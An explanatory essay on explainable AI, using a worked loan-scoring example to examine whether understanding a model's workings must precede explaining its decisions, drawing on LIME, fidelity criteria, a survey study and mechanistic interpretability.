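# Must an AI model be understood before its decisions can be explained? Interpretability and explainability

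## What do "interpretability" and "explainability" mean, and what would it mean for one to come first?

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn rules from examples. Training produces a model, a function that takes an input, such as the details of a loan application, and returns an output, such as a score. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models in decisions about people, but many are too large for anyone to follow how they get from input to output. The field that works on this problem is called explainable AI, or XAI. Its two central terms are interpretability, the degree to which people can understand a model, and explainability, the capacity to give an account of why a model produced an output.

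Some researchers hold that interpretability comes before explainability, meaning that some understanding is needed before anyone can explain a decision. Others put explanation first. Researchers also define both words in conflicting ways. Much of the disagreement depends on what has to be understood, who has to understand it, and what "first" means. A small example is enough to separate these questions.

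### A loan refusal

Suppose that a lender scores applicants with this formula:

score = 4 × income − 10 × missed payments − 0.5 × debt ratio

Income is measured in units of $10,000 and the debt ratio in percent, and the lender approves anyone who scores 0 or more. An applicant with an income of $50,000, one missed payment and a debt ratio of 30 scores 20 − 10 − 15 = −5, so the lender refuses the loan. This formula is simplified, but real lenders use similar ones. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) describe sparse additive models, in which each of a few features adds or subtracts its own points, as the most common kind in financial risk scoring.

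Understanding this model means knowing what it does with any applicant. Someone who has the formula can work out the score of a person who has not applied yet. They can also see how the factors compare. One missed payment lowers the score by as much as $25,000 of income raises it, or by as much as a 20-point increase in the debt ratio lowers it.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of understanding. A model is simulatable if a person can carry out the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether someone can prove that it will settle on a single solution. The loan formula is simulatable and decomposable, but whether it has algorithmic transparency depends on how the lender arrived at the weights.

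None of this includes knowing why a missed payment takes off 10 points and not 12. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) makes the same point about Newton's law of gravity, which is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. Explaining the 10 would require knowledge about borrowers. Even a readable weight can mislead about the reason behind it. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.

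Explaining the refusal is a smaller job because it concerns one applicant and one outcome. The lender can do it in several ways. For example, it can list how income added 20 points, the missed payment subtracted 10 and the debt ratio subtracted 15. Such a list is an attribution, an explanation that assigns each input feature a share of the output. The shares depend on the baseline, which here is zero. If the baseline were a typical applicant with a debt ratio of 40, this applicant's ratio of 30 would add 5 points instead of subtracting 15.

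The lender can also give a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the decision. With no missed payment, the score would have been +5. With an income of $62,500 or a debt ratio of 20, it would have been 0. Any one of these changes would have got the applicant the loan.

Or the lender can state a rule that covers the case: it refuses everyone who earns $50,000 or less, has missed at least one payment and has a debt ratio of 30 or more. The rule is true, the applicant meets all three conditions, and it reveals very little about the weights.

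### The same refusal from a neural network

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of simple units joined by numerical weights. There may be many thousands of these weights. The network takes the same three numbers and returns −5, so the lender refuses the same applicant. An engineer can print every weight but still can't read off how much a missed payment lowers the result.

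The network is an opaque model, or black box, because its workings are hidden or too complex for people to follow. The formula is an intrinsically interpretable model, meaning that people can inspect its form directly. Short rule lists and small decision trees are also intrinsically interpretable.

Both labels depend on who is looking at the model and how complex it is. If the lender keeps the formula secret, it is opaque to the applicant but clear to the lender's staff. With two thousand more inputs, the formula would still be a weighted sum, but nobody could hold it in mind. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable as a class, because a big enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) found that in practice researchers mostly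 use size as a rough measure, such as the number of non-zero weights in a linear model, the depth of a tree or the number of conditions in a rule.

With the formula, the lender could read explanations directly from the model. With the network, it needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. The simplest method is to run the network again with the missed payments set to zero. If the network now approves, the lender has a counterfactual explanation without having looked at any weights. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) brought such explanations into the debate over European data protection law. Methods that can handle any model are called "model-agnostic". They work only from inputs and outputs and, as the textbook chapter *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* notes, have no access to weights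 by definition.

Rerunning the network for one applicant explains one decision. Guidotti and colleagues treat explaining the whole model as a separate problem, because it requires something that people can understand and that imitates the black box across all cases, not just the reasons for one outcome. For example, the lender might collect the network's answers for ten thousand applicants and fit a simple model to them. If the result were the loan formula, the formula would now be an explanation of the network, although earlier it was the model itself.

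It might also be a wrong explanation. Faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model actually does. Suppose that the network has in effect learned this rule:

score = 5 − 10 × missed payments

That gives −5 for the refused applicant and +5 with no missed payment, the same as the formula. But the network ignores income and debt. "Without the missed payment you would have got the loan" is therefore true of both models, while "With an income of $62,500 you would have got the loan" is true only of the formula. The attribution of 20, −10 and −15 is also correct only for the formula.

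Here, testing a few more applicants would expose the difference. Someone earning $200,000 with one missed payment and the same debt ratio passes under the formula and fails under the network. The case is harder when two models agree on every applicant. For example, a lender could look up each decision in an enormous table that lists the formula's answer for every possible applicant. The lender would make the same decisions as the formula without weighing anything. Guidotti and colleagues measure fidelity by agreement in outputs, so by their measure the formula explains the table perfectly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set a stricter requirement, that a faithful explanation reflect the reasoning process behind the prediction. Among the assumptions they identify behind tests of faithfulness is that models that make the same predictions use the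 same reasoning.

Authors also disagree about how much a faithful explanation must contain. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, require it to be sound (true to the model) and complete (sufficient to compute the output). Zhong and colleagues accept one true reason, provided the applicant is told that there may be others. They even allow the lender to add conditions that the model never used. By their definition, the letter with three conditions (income, missed payments, debt ratio) faithfully explains the network that uses only missed payments, because everyone who meets all three conditions has missed a payment. They argue that the lender could have split its one rule into several narrower rules with the same effect and then quoted one of them. The narrower rules would give loans to the same people,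 but an applicant who reads the letter will still wrongly conclude that income counted.

### Two things called interpretable

In the loan case, "interpretable" can describe either the model or an explanation. A model's interpretability is how well a person can understand how it turns inputs into outputs, while an explanation's interpretability is how well a given audience can understand the explanation.

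Gambhir and colleagues apply "interpretability" to models and define it as the ability to understand, or at least approximate, a model's inner workings. Markus and colleagues apply it to explanations, and require an explanation to be compact and to give a single rationale that is similar for similar cases. They count a system as explainable if the model is intrinsically interpretable, or if an opaque model comes with an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful. So when one researcher calls the network "uninterpretable" and another calls the network together with its letter "interpretable", they may agree on every fact about the case.

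The two properties vary independently. A lender that uses the formula can send the applicant a page of algebra, which most applicants couldn't interpret even though the model is interpretable. A lender that uses the network can send the sentence about the missed payment, which anyone can follow. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) tries to join the two. It holds that we must judge a model's interpretability by that of the explanations derived from it, but acknowledges that an explanation with a sound basis in the model may still be too complex for its audience.

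The word "interpretability" has been used loosely for at least a decade. Lipton wrote in 2016 that it had "no formal technical meaning". Researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and they wanted interpretability for reasons as different as trust, causal discovery and fairness. He sorted the proposals into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds the advice that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should define it first. Not everyone separates interpretability from explainability even now. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) counts any work that aims "to explain or analyze an AI model" as interpretability.

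The thesis that interpretability comes first can be either of two claims, depending on whether "interpretability" refers to an account of a decision or to the model itself. The comprehensibility claim is that people must be able to understand an account for it to explain a decision to them. The understanding-first claim is that someone must understand how the model works before anyone can explain its decisions.

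The comprehensibility claim is about the explanation and the person who receives it. The understanding-first claim is about the model, and the "someone" who must understand it may be an engineer the applicant never meets. Neither claim implies the other. The page of algebra meets the understanding-first requirement because the lender's staff understand the formula, but most applicants can't understand it. Applicants can understand the sentence about the missed payment even when it comes from a lender whose network nobody understands.

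Lipton points out that people give reasons for their decisions without anyone having inspected how their brains work. This is awkward for the claim that understanding must come first, which, read strictly, implies that a loan officer who refuses an application and says why has explained nothing. But the 2018 version adds that people may decide by one process and explain by another, so the example may show only that listeners tolerate explanations of uncertain accuracy.

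### Four meanings of "comes first"

Even with the claims separated, "comes first" can express four different relations between understanding a model and explaining its decisions:

- Understanding may be necessary for explanation: where nobody understands the model, nobody can explain what it decided.
- Understanding may be sufficient for explanation: whoever understands the model can thereby explain its decisions.
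- Understanding may come earlier in the order of work: people study the model, and afterwards they write the explanation.
- People may need understanding in order to check an explanation: without it they may have a true explanation and be unable to establish that it is true.

It is easy to confuse the claim that interpretability is necessary for explainability with the claim that it is sufficient. *GFGE* (Jinfeng Zhong, 2026), which proposes a general framework for generating explanations, reviews researchers' positions on how the two are related. One group treats interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability, on the ground that transparent models can explain their outputs by default. A prerequisite is a necessary condition, but this reason only supports the claim that interpretability is sufficient. Another group is said to reverse the relation, holding that explainable models are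 interpretable by default but that not every interpretable model yields a valid explanation. Yet if every explainable model is interpretable, then interpretability is necessary for explainability, which is what the first group claims.

In the loan case, some of the four relations can hold without the others. For example, a clerk reruns the network with no missed payments, sees an approval, and writes to the applicant that the missed payment made the difference, though nobody understands the network. If the letter explains the refusal, understanding the model was not necessary for explaining its decision.

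Someone who thinks understanding must come first can reply in two ways. They can deny that the letter is an explanation, since it gives what would have changed the outcome but not how the network reached it. Or they can say that the rerun gave the clerk a little understanding of the model. Gambhir and colleagues lean towards the second reply. They hold that some interpretability must always precede explanation, but accept probing a model's responses as one way of getting it. (They also use "explainability" more narrowly, to mean connecting what one has learned about the model to existing knowledge of the field.) This makes the necessity claim easier to defend but also weaker, because if one rerun counts as understanding, the claim rules out hardly any explanation a lender would want to give.

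Understanding the formula seems sufficient for explaining its decisions, because an analyst who understands it and has the applicant's data can produce every explanation listed above. Understanding is not necessary, though, since the clerk produced one of those explanations for the network without understanding it. It is also sufficient only if explaining means being able to produce a correct account. If explaining means that the applicant ends up understanding, neither the analyst's grasp of the formula nor publishing it would guarantee that. As Jinfeng Zhong puts it, whether the recipient understands is an empirical question.

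A survey of the order in which practitioners study and explain their models could not show that one depends on the other. A lender could send out automatic letters about missed payments from the day its network goes live, and its engineers might start to study the network only a year later, after complaints. Explanation would then have come first. At another firm, an analyst might study the formula on Monday and write a letter on Tuesday from a rerun alone, so that understanding came first but contributed nothing to the letter.

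How to check an explanation depends on whether it is about the model's outputs or its process. "Without the missed payment you would have got the loan" is a claim about outputs, and rerunning the model without the missed payment is enough to test it. "The lender's system weighed your debts against your income" is a claim about process. Reruns can refute it for the network that ignores both debts and income, but they cannot distinguish the formula from the table that reproduces all its answers, because the two give the same answer for every applicant. Telling them apart requires looking inside the system.

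This may be the relation for which the understanding-first side has its best case, because the case holds even when the clerk succeeds. The clerk can write a true sentence about the network's process by luck, but neither the clerk nor the applicant could show that it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and hold that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they understood the model, they would not need an explanation. People instead judge plausibility, meaning how convincing they find the explanation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's worrying example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation. The judge takes the explanation as an account of what the model did, but it does not match what the model did.

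## Does an explanation that nobody can understand explain anything?

The comprehensibility claim is the more modest of the two claims, and the argument for it is short:

1. To explain a decision to someone is to give them an account from which they can come to understand why the decision went as it did.
2. People can come to understand a decision from an account only if they can understand the account.
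3. So an account that a person cannot understand does not explain the decision to that person.

This covers only one person at a time. A page of algebra that explains nothing to the applicant may explain a great deal to an engineer. To conclude that some accounts explain nothing at all, the argument needs another premise:

4. An account that explains a decision explains it to somebody.
5. So an account that nobody can understand explains nothing.

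Premise 1 depends on the word "can". Requiring the recipient to actually understand would be too strict, since a lender that sends a clear letter has explained its decision even if the applicant throws the letter away unread. But an intention to be understood isn't enough. Zhong defines explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account "intended to make" an outcome understandable, and a lender might send the page of algebra with that intention. Zhong adds, however, that the communication must be intelligible to its recipient. Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues, in *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, compare explanations to solvents. A liquid is a solvent of salt only if it could dissolve salt, but it is one even if nobody ever puts salt in it.

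The applicant could understand the decision without being able to follow the algebra, which seems to be a counterexample to premise 2. Suppose they take the algebra to a debt adviser, who reads it and tells them that the missed payment made the difference. But it was the adviser's sentence, which they understood, that explained the decision to them. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues make this distinction more generally in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*. They call weights, gradients and anything else that comes out of a model "evidence", and hold that evidence has no inherent meaning. It becomes an explanation when someone gives it a meaning that answers a user's "why" question.

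Premise 4 is the most open to dispute. Rizzo and colleagues quote a view that supports it, which holds that an explanation is an interaction between what someone offers and what the learner knows, believes and wants, rather than a property of a text or diagram. But some philosophers of science hold that an account too complex for any human can still be an explanation. If they are right, the argument gets only as far as step 3, which is still enough for the refused applicant, who wants an explanation addressed to them.

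### Three answers to the applicant

Suppose the lender's network has a million weights and has in effect learned the earlier rule, 5 − 10 × missed payments. The lender could send the applicant any of three answers: a list of all the weights, "Your profile did not meet our standard", or "One missed payment lowered your score by 10 points, and you were 5 short".

Markus and colleagues set requirements that can be used to grade explanations. They say explainability requires both interpretability and fidelity. Interpretability consists of clarity (a single rationale, similar for similar cases) and parsimony (compactness). Fidelity consists of completeness (enough information to compute the output) and soundness (accuracy about the model).

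| Answer | Clarity | Parsimony | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of a million weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Your profile did not meet our standard" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "One missed payment cost you 10 points and you were 5 short" | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |

The list of weights does surprisingly well, failing only on parsimony. Together with a diagram of how the units connect, it would let an engineer compute every applicant's score. It even passes on clarity, because Markus and colleagues reason that an explanation of a whole model usually gives one rationale for all cases.

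The length of the lender's list may not be the main problem, though. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) counts the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, although a developer might find it overwhelming. It also counts deep decision trees and linear models with very many inputs, provided the inputs themselves are interpretable. A programmer can open the Linux code at any point and read it. If the lender cut its list to the ten largest weights, the list would be compact, but the applicant would understand no more than before. Markus and colleagues mention this only in passing, when they say that attributions are parsimonious as long as the feature itself is understandable.

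"Your profile did not meet our standard" has the opposite fault. It is true and anyone can understand it, but it only restates the refusal. So being comprehensible is not enough to make a statement an explanation, and the argument above does not imply that it is.

The sentence about the missed payment is the best of the three, but strictly speaking it fails too. It lets the applicant work out that they would have scored +5 with a clean record, but not what someone with a different income would score, because it omits the fact that the network ignores income. Markus and colleagues accept this, stating that attributions give only a partial explanation and do not satisfy completeness. Taken literally, their definitions would mean that an attribution can never make an opaque model explainable, yet they list attribution among the methods of explainable AI. It makes more sense to treat the four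 properties as matters of degree. Markus and colleagues come close to this view when they say that how much each property matters depends on why the explanation is wanted.

### Why the two requirements conflict

Markus and colleagues take the idea that explainability needs both interpretability and fidelity from *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). Gilpin and colleagues judge an explanation by its interpretability and its "completeness", which is roughly what Markus and colleagues call fidelity. An explanation is more complete if it lets people anticipate what the system will do in more situations.

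They argue that it is difficult for an explanation to be both complete and easy to understand. A list of all its operations and parameters would completely explain any neural network. Their example is ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million learned parameters, which performs about 10 billion operations to label one picture, so nobody could read the list. The descriptions that people find easiest to read often have little predictive power.

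Gilpin and colleagues also warn against pursuing readability alone. If researchers judge explanations by people's ratings, simple ones will tend to win, and the resulting systems may persuade instead of inform. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to increase trust when users cannot understand its limitations. They propose letting users move from a simple description to a more detailed one, and judging a method by how it performs across that range. The lender could, for example, send the sentence about the missed payment with a link to a fuller account.

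They write that explainable models are "interpretable by default" but that the reverse does not always hold. This makes interpretability necessary for explainability, but they say explicitly that it is not enough on its own.

Although the sentence is about models, it gives at most partial support to the understanding-first claim. Gilpin and colleagues count a system as interpretable if it produces descriptions that are simple enough for a person to understand, in a vocabulary meaningful to the user. This is a condition on descriptions, which are the subject of the comprehensibility claim. Gilpin and colleagues want the descriptions to be of the system's internals, but they don't require that anyone understand those internals before the descriptions exist.

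### How methods build the condition in

Some researchers define an explanation as something expressed in terms that people can understand. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) first define interpretation as mapping an abstract concept, such as a class that the network predicts, into a domain that humans can make sense of. Images and texts are such domains because people can look at them or read them, unlike lists of undocumented inputs or word embeddings, the long strings of numbers that many language systems use in place of words. They then define an explanation as the collection of features of the interpretable domain that contributed to a particular decision. If a network labels a photograph "boat", the explanation might be a heatmap of the pixels that most supported the label.

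This definition requires the domain, but not the model, to be interpretable before a decision can be explained. Montavon and colleagues use "understanding" to mean a functional understanding, which characterises the network's behaviour without trying to uncover its inner workings. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) criticises the definition as unnecessarily narrow, since people often want more from an explanation than a collection of features. For example, an applicant told only that "missed payments" contributed to a decision might reasonably ask how much they contributed.

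Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, put the condition into a formula instead. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the way the opaque model behaves on similar cases. It returns

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the case to explain, such as one applicant's data, and ξ(x) is the explanation that LIME returns for it.
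- f is the opaque model. In classification, f(x) is the probability that x belongs to a certain class, such as "refuse".
- G is a family of models that people can potentially read, such as linear models or decision trees, and g is one member of that family.
- πₓ measures how close other cases are to x, so that closer cases count for more.
- L(f, g, πₓ) measures how badly g reproduces the outputs of f near x. A low value means that g is locally faithful.
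- Ω(g) measures how complex g is, for example by the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.
- "argmin" picks the g for which the sum in brackets is smallest.

To calculate L, LIME uses a second description of the case, x′, in terms that people can read. For a text, x′ is a string of ones and zeros that records which words are present, whatever representation the model itself uses. For a picture, it records which patches are present. LIME removes parts of x′ at random, turns each altered description z′ back into an input z that the model accepts, and runs the model to obtain f(z). It then compares this with the simple model's answer, g(z′):

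L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Ω determines how much accuracy LIME gives up for simplicity. Suppose that, for the lender's original formula, an explanation that uses all three factors fits perfectly (L = 0), while one that uses only missed payments has L = 5. If Ω adds 1 per factor, the totals are 3 and 6, and LIME returns the three-factor explanation. If Ω adds 4 per factor, the totals are 12 and 9, and LIME returns the shorter, less accurate one. For texts, Ribeiro and colleagues use a hard limit of K words, with an infinite penalty for anything longer. They suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle, but in their experiments they keep it constant. (How faithful even the best g is to f is a separate dispute.)

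### When the features mean nothing

Ω can count the parts of an explanation, but it doesn't measure whether the reader knows what the parts are. Ribeiro and colleagues call it a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability". x′ makes the parts readable, and a person has to design it.

Suppose the lender's network takes as its inputs 300 numbers that another program has computed from bank statements, instead of income, missed payments and debt. If the lender fitted a simple model directly to those numbers, the applicant might hear that number 41 lowered their score by 6 and number 207 by 3. The explanation would have a small Ω and perhaps a small L, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. By Montavon and colleagues' definition, it would not be an explanation.

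The lender could describe the same statements in readable terms, such as "was overdrawn in March". But those terms may not include the feature the model relied on. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". No list of present and absent patches can explain that label, because the sepia tone covers the whole picture.

People may not understand an explanation even when it is in plain words. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for child welfare screeners, who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The model was a linear regression, a standard example of an interpretable model, with over 400 features that people had chosen by hand and named in ordinary language. The tool showed screeners a risk score from 1 to 20 and each feature's contribution to it. Most of their confusion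 and distrust came from the features rather than the type of model or explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as whether the family received food aid, struck them as irrelevant to the risk.

Zytek and colleagues conclude that models are only as interpretable as their features. They base this on experience in five projects, not on a controlled comparison, so we can't tell how much better the screeners would have done with other wording. But the projects do show that neither a simple model nor hand-picked features guarantee an explanation that the audience can use. Of 49 papers the researchers found that claimed to produce interpretable features, only 18 concretely defined such a feature.

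A reader can also know every word of an explanation and still misunderstand it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) makes it a premise of interpretability that each concept means the same thing in the model as it does to the user. If the lender records a payment that is one day late as "missed", an applicant who has always paid in the end may conclude from the letter that the lender has confused them with somebody else.

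### Is the claim true only by definition?

An obvious objection is that the comprehensibility claim is empty. If explaining something to a person means enabling them to understand it, an account they cannot understand by definition doesn't explain it to them.

This is largely right about step 3 of the argument. The step follows from what "explaining to someone" means, so we can't use it to decide whether anyone needs to look inside the lender's network. It is still somewhat useful, because it replaces a question about words with one that people can investigate, namely whether these applicants can understand this letter. Any builders of the child welfare tool who had assumed that ordinary language was enough would have been wrong.

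Step 5 implies that an account can be accurate and complete and still explain nothing. Braverman and colleagues tested whether people agree. They recruited 297 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave them stories about scientists who had produced an account of, for example, how colour experiences arise in the brain. In some stories, specialists could understand the account. In others, nobody could, because it was too complex or referred to things that were too strange. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the account was an explanation, from −3 to +3.

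Among people who had taken fewer than five college science courses, accurate accounts that specialists could follow averaged 1.29, while the three kinds of account that nobody could follow averaged between −0.61 and −0.86. All three differences were statistically significant. Participants with more science training showed the same pattern (0.77 against −0.37 to −1.1), but only one of their three differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. With 22 to 30 responses per condition, the study could easily have missed real differences in that group.

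The ratings were closer to −1 than to −3 and varied a lot from person to person. They should have been close to −3 if "an explanation that nobody can understand" were a contradiction in terms, like "married bachelor". So step 5 seems to be a condition that many people are inclined to accept but that doesn't follow from the meaning of "explanation".

However, people's usage also raises a problem for Markus and colleagues. Participants with more science training did not rate accounts that later proved false significantly lower than accurate ones, although those with less training did. If usage settled the matter, the case for requiring fidelity might be weaker than the case for requiring interpretability. That would be bad for a refused applicant, who has a practical reason to want a true account, whether or not they would call a false one an explanation.

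### Understandable to whom?

The other objection is that understandability varies. Ribeiro and colleagues expect machine learning practitioners to understand small Bayesian networks (diagrams of how variables depend on one another), and laypeople to prefer a few weighted features. Guidotti and colleagues add that it depends on the time available, since people need something simple in an imminent disaster, while a loan officer may want a more exhaustive account. The simpler version isn't always more useful, either. Zytek and colleagues found that security analysts got more from raw network logs than from the features engineers had derived from them, because the logs were more familiar. If the same account is an explanation for the analyst but not for the engineer's manager, there may seem to be no fact about whether anybody has explained anything.

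One reply is to include the audience in the definition. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. A model is explainable if some such representation is accurate, is in a language that the audience understands, and achieves its purpose. On this definition, whether the lender's letter explains the refusal is a definite question once the audience and purpose are specified, such as this applicant deciding whether to appeal.

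But this leaves "understands" undefined, and Markus and colleagues complain that definitions centred on the user generally do. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose to define it by what a person can do. They sort the relevant abilities into six groups, which apply to the loan case as follows:

- **Recognising:** the applicant can tell that the letter reports a refusal.
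- **Assessing:** they can notice that something is wrong, for instance that they never missed a payment.
- **Predicting:** they can say roughly how the system would treat another application.
- **Intervening:** they know what to change to get a different result, or, in a developer's case, how to change the system itself.
- **Explaining:** they can say which causes or components produced the result.
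- **Designing:** they could specify a system that works this way, part by part.

The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but Speith and colleagues do not treat the order as strict. Someone might be able to explain how a system reached its output without knowing enough about the subject to assess whether the output was appropriate. Not every explanation should aim for the most demanding ability. In their example, a company's hiring system ranks a woman, April, too low for an interview. To find out whether the company treated her unfairly, she needs to be able to assess what led to her rejection. An outside auditor needs to be able to assess the system's statistics and predict that it will stay fair. A developer who finds the system unfair needs to be able to change it.

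The objection then specifies what an explanation should enable its recipient to do. "Your profile did not meet our standard" only lets the applicant recognise a refusal. The sentence about the missed payment lets them check their records and predict that a clean record would have got them the loan. It does little to help them intervene, because they can't go back and make the payment. At a lender that used the original formula, they would be better off hearing that an income of $62,500 would have been enough.

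The account also affects how researchers should test explanations. Speith and colleagues rule out asking people whether they understand, since people can feel that they understand without having the abilities. They suggest asking people to reformulate the explanation or predict a range of hypothetical cases, because someone could repeat an explanation by rote or guess a single prediction correctly.

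Krishnan, a critic whom Speith and colleagues discuss, objects that abilities are more plausibly a result of interpretability than part of what it is. A person might understand the refusal perfectly and lack the words to explain it. Speith and colleagues largely concede this and say they are offering a useful working concept, not a theory of what understanding is. Krishnan also argues that researchers could skip the concept and work directly on goals such as fairness. Speith and colleagues reply that different goals often require the same abilities, and that when a goal goes unmet, it helps to know which ability an explanation was supposed to provide. I find this convincing in the applicant's case, where it is easier to test whether they can tell what to change than whether they understand.

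The abilities also require different amounts of knowledge about the model. People can recognise an output without knowing how the system works inside, and they can learn to predict its outputs by watching what goes in and what comes out. To change how the system processes its inputs, they need to know how it turns them into outputs. A lender whose staff don't understand their own network could therefore still give an applicant the information they need to decide whether to reapply, but a developer who has to repair that network would need to understand how it works.

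## Must someone understand how the model works before its decisions can be explained?

The understanding-first claim is that someone must understand how a network works before its decisions can be explained, just as someone must before it can be repaired. Gambhir and colleagues, who are physicists, come close to saying this outright. They sort scientific models by whether they are interpretable and explainable, and conclude that in general no model is explainable without being interpretable.

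### Four kinds of model

Interpretability here is again a grasp of the model's inner workings, at least approximately. Explainability is the ability to map that interpretation onto existing knowledge in the relevant science. This gives four combinations:

| Interpretable? | Explainable? | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Newton's law of gravity | It is easy to compute, and its parts have physical meanings |
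| Yes | No | Formulas for the density of dark matter halos, which cosmologists fit to simulations | Cosmologists know what each parameter does to the curve, but not why the curve has that shape |
| No | Yes | None | |
| No | No | Proprietary language models; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Users have no access to the language models, and AlphaFold is extremely hard to interpret |

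Gambhir and colleagues leave one category empty because they think explaining a model takes two steps. Someone must identify a component or behaviour of the model before they can relate it to what scientists in the field already know.

Gambhir and colleagues defend the view that explanation requires interpretation against some apparent exceptions. One comes from quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together. Physicists calculate its predictions in stages called loops, and each extra loop makes the calculation harder. A ten-loop prediction would involve a series of nearly impossible integrals, so it would be difficult to interpret, but it would still seem explainable because it follows from a theory that physicists know well. Gambhir and colleagues reply that physicists could still see how the result scales with the strength of the force, or where it becomes infinite,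 and that this partial interpretation makes the prediction explainable.

Another example is a neural network called a flow, which physicists train as a fast substitute, or surrogate, for a slow simulation. The network's inner workings stay opaque, but physicists can vary the noise in its input and examine how it behaves in extreme cases. The surrogate is explainable if they understand, in terms of the underlying physics, where it works and where it fails.

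AlphaFold's designers built in the fact that parts of a protein that lie close together tend to have correlated histories of mutation, and biologists can use this fact to explain its predictions. Gambhir and colleagues say that AlphaFold is no exception either, because nobody could discuss this mechanism without having interpreted the model's structure. But if they are right, AlphaFold is partly interpretable and partly explainable, and it doesn't belong in the category where they put it.

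### How much understanding is enough?

These examples illustrate the claim but can't really test it, because the definitions already guarantee it. If explainability is the ability to map an interpretation onto scientific knowledge, no model can be explainable without an interpretation. Elsewhere in their review, Gambhir and colleagues are less strict. They write that interpretability is only "sometimes necessary" for an explainable model, and that a surrogate may get much of its explainability from the simulation it copies. A physicist who has checked that the surrogate agrees with the simulation could then explain a prediction by pointing to the simulation, while knowing almost nothing about how the surrogate produced it.

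They would presumably count the check as partial interpretation, like the clerk's rerun of the lender's network. But if testing responses is partial interpretation for the surrogate, it should be for proprietary language models too, and then it is hard to see why those models count as uninterpretable. Their users can't see the code, but they can send the models slightly different questions and compare the answers.

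Another difficulty is that explainability in this sense would mean connecting the lender's network's 10 points for a missed payment with what economists know about borrowers, but the applicant asked how the network came to refuse them. Gambhir and colleagues would class most of the answer to that question as interpretation. So someone could accept everything they say and still believe that the clerk's letter explained the refusal.

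Whether the understanding-first claim is plausible therefore depends on how much understanding it demands. Somebody might know any of these things about the lender's network:

- how one output changes when one input changes, which is what the clerk found out
- how the outputs vary across a wide range of inputs, which is what physicists know about the surrogate
- how the designers arranged the network before training, which is what biologists know about AlphaFold
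- what the weights have learned to do, step by step

The claim is nearly trivial if the clerk's knowledge counts as understanding. But if someone must know what the weights have learned, the claim is substantial and would rule out most of the explanations that lenders could give today.

Understanding a model isn't always enough to explain it in Gambhir and colleagues' sense. Their example of a maximally unexplainable model is a table that stores the right answer for every case in its training data. Anyone can see how such a table works, but the only explanation for one of its answers is that the answer was in the table, and one can't learn anything from it about cases that aren't there.

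### Studying a network like an organism

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue for the demanding kind of understanding. They are philosophers, and they think that researchers should study a complex network as biologists study an organism, by finding its working parts and how the parts interact. This is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers the computations that a network has learned. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

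1. Programmers choose a network's layout, but training determines what its parts do, and programmers usually can't anticipate the result.
2. Researchers in explainable AI mostly "divide and conquer": they develop separate methods for separate purposes, such as LIME for finding the features that influenced a decision and counterfactuals for telling people what to change.
3. These methods don't reveal how the learned structure turns inputs into outputs, and nobody can work this out by collecting their separate results.
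4. Without knowing the structure, people can't reliably predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs, and there are usually too many possible inputs to test them all.
5. Safety requires such predictions, so researchers need to study the structure.

Their main example of what the separate methods miss is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. An attribution method could show that the label mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made it easy to explain the mistake and predict others like it.

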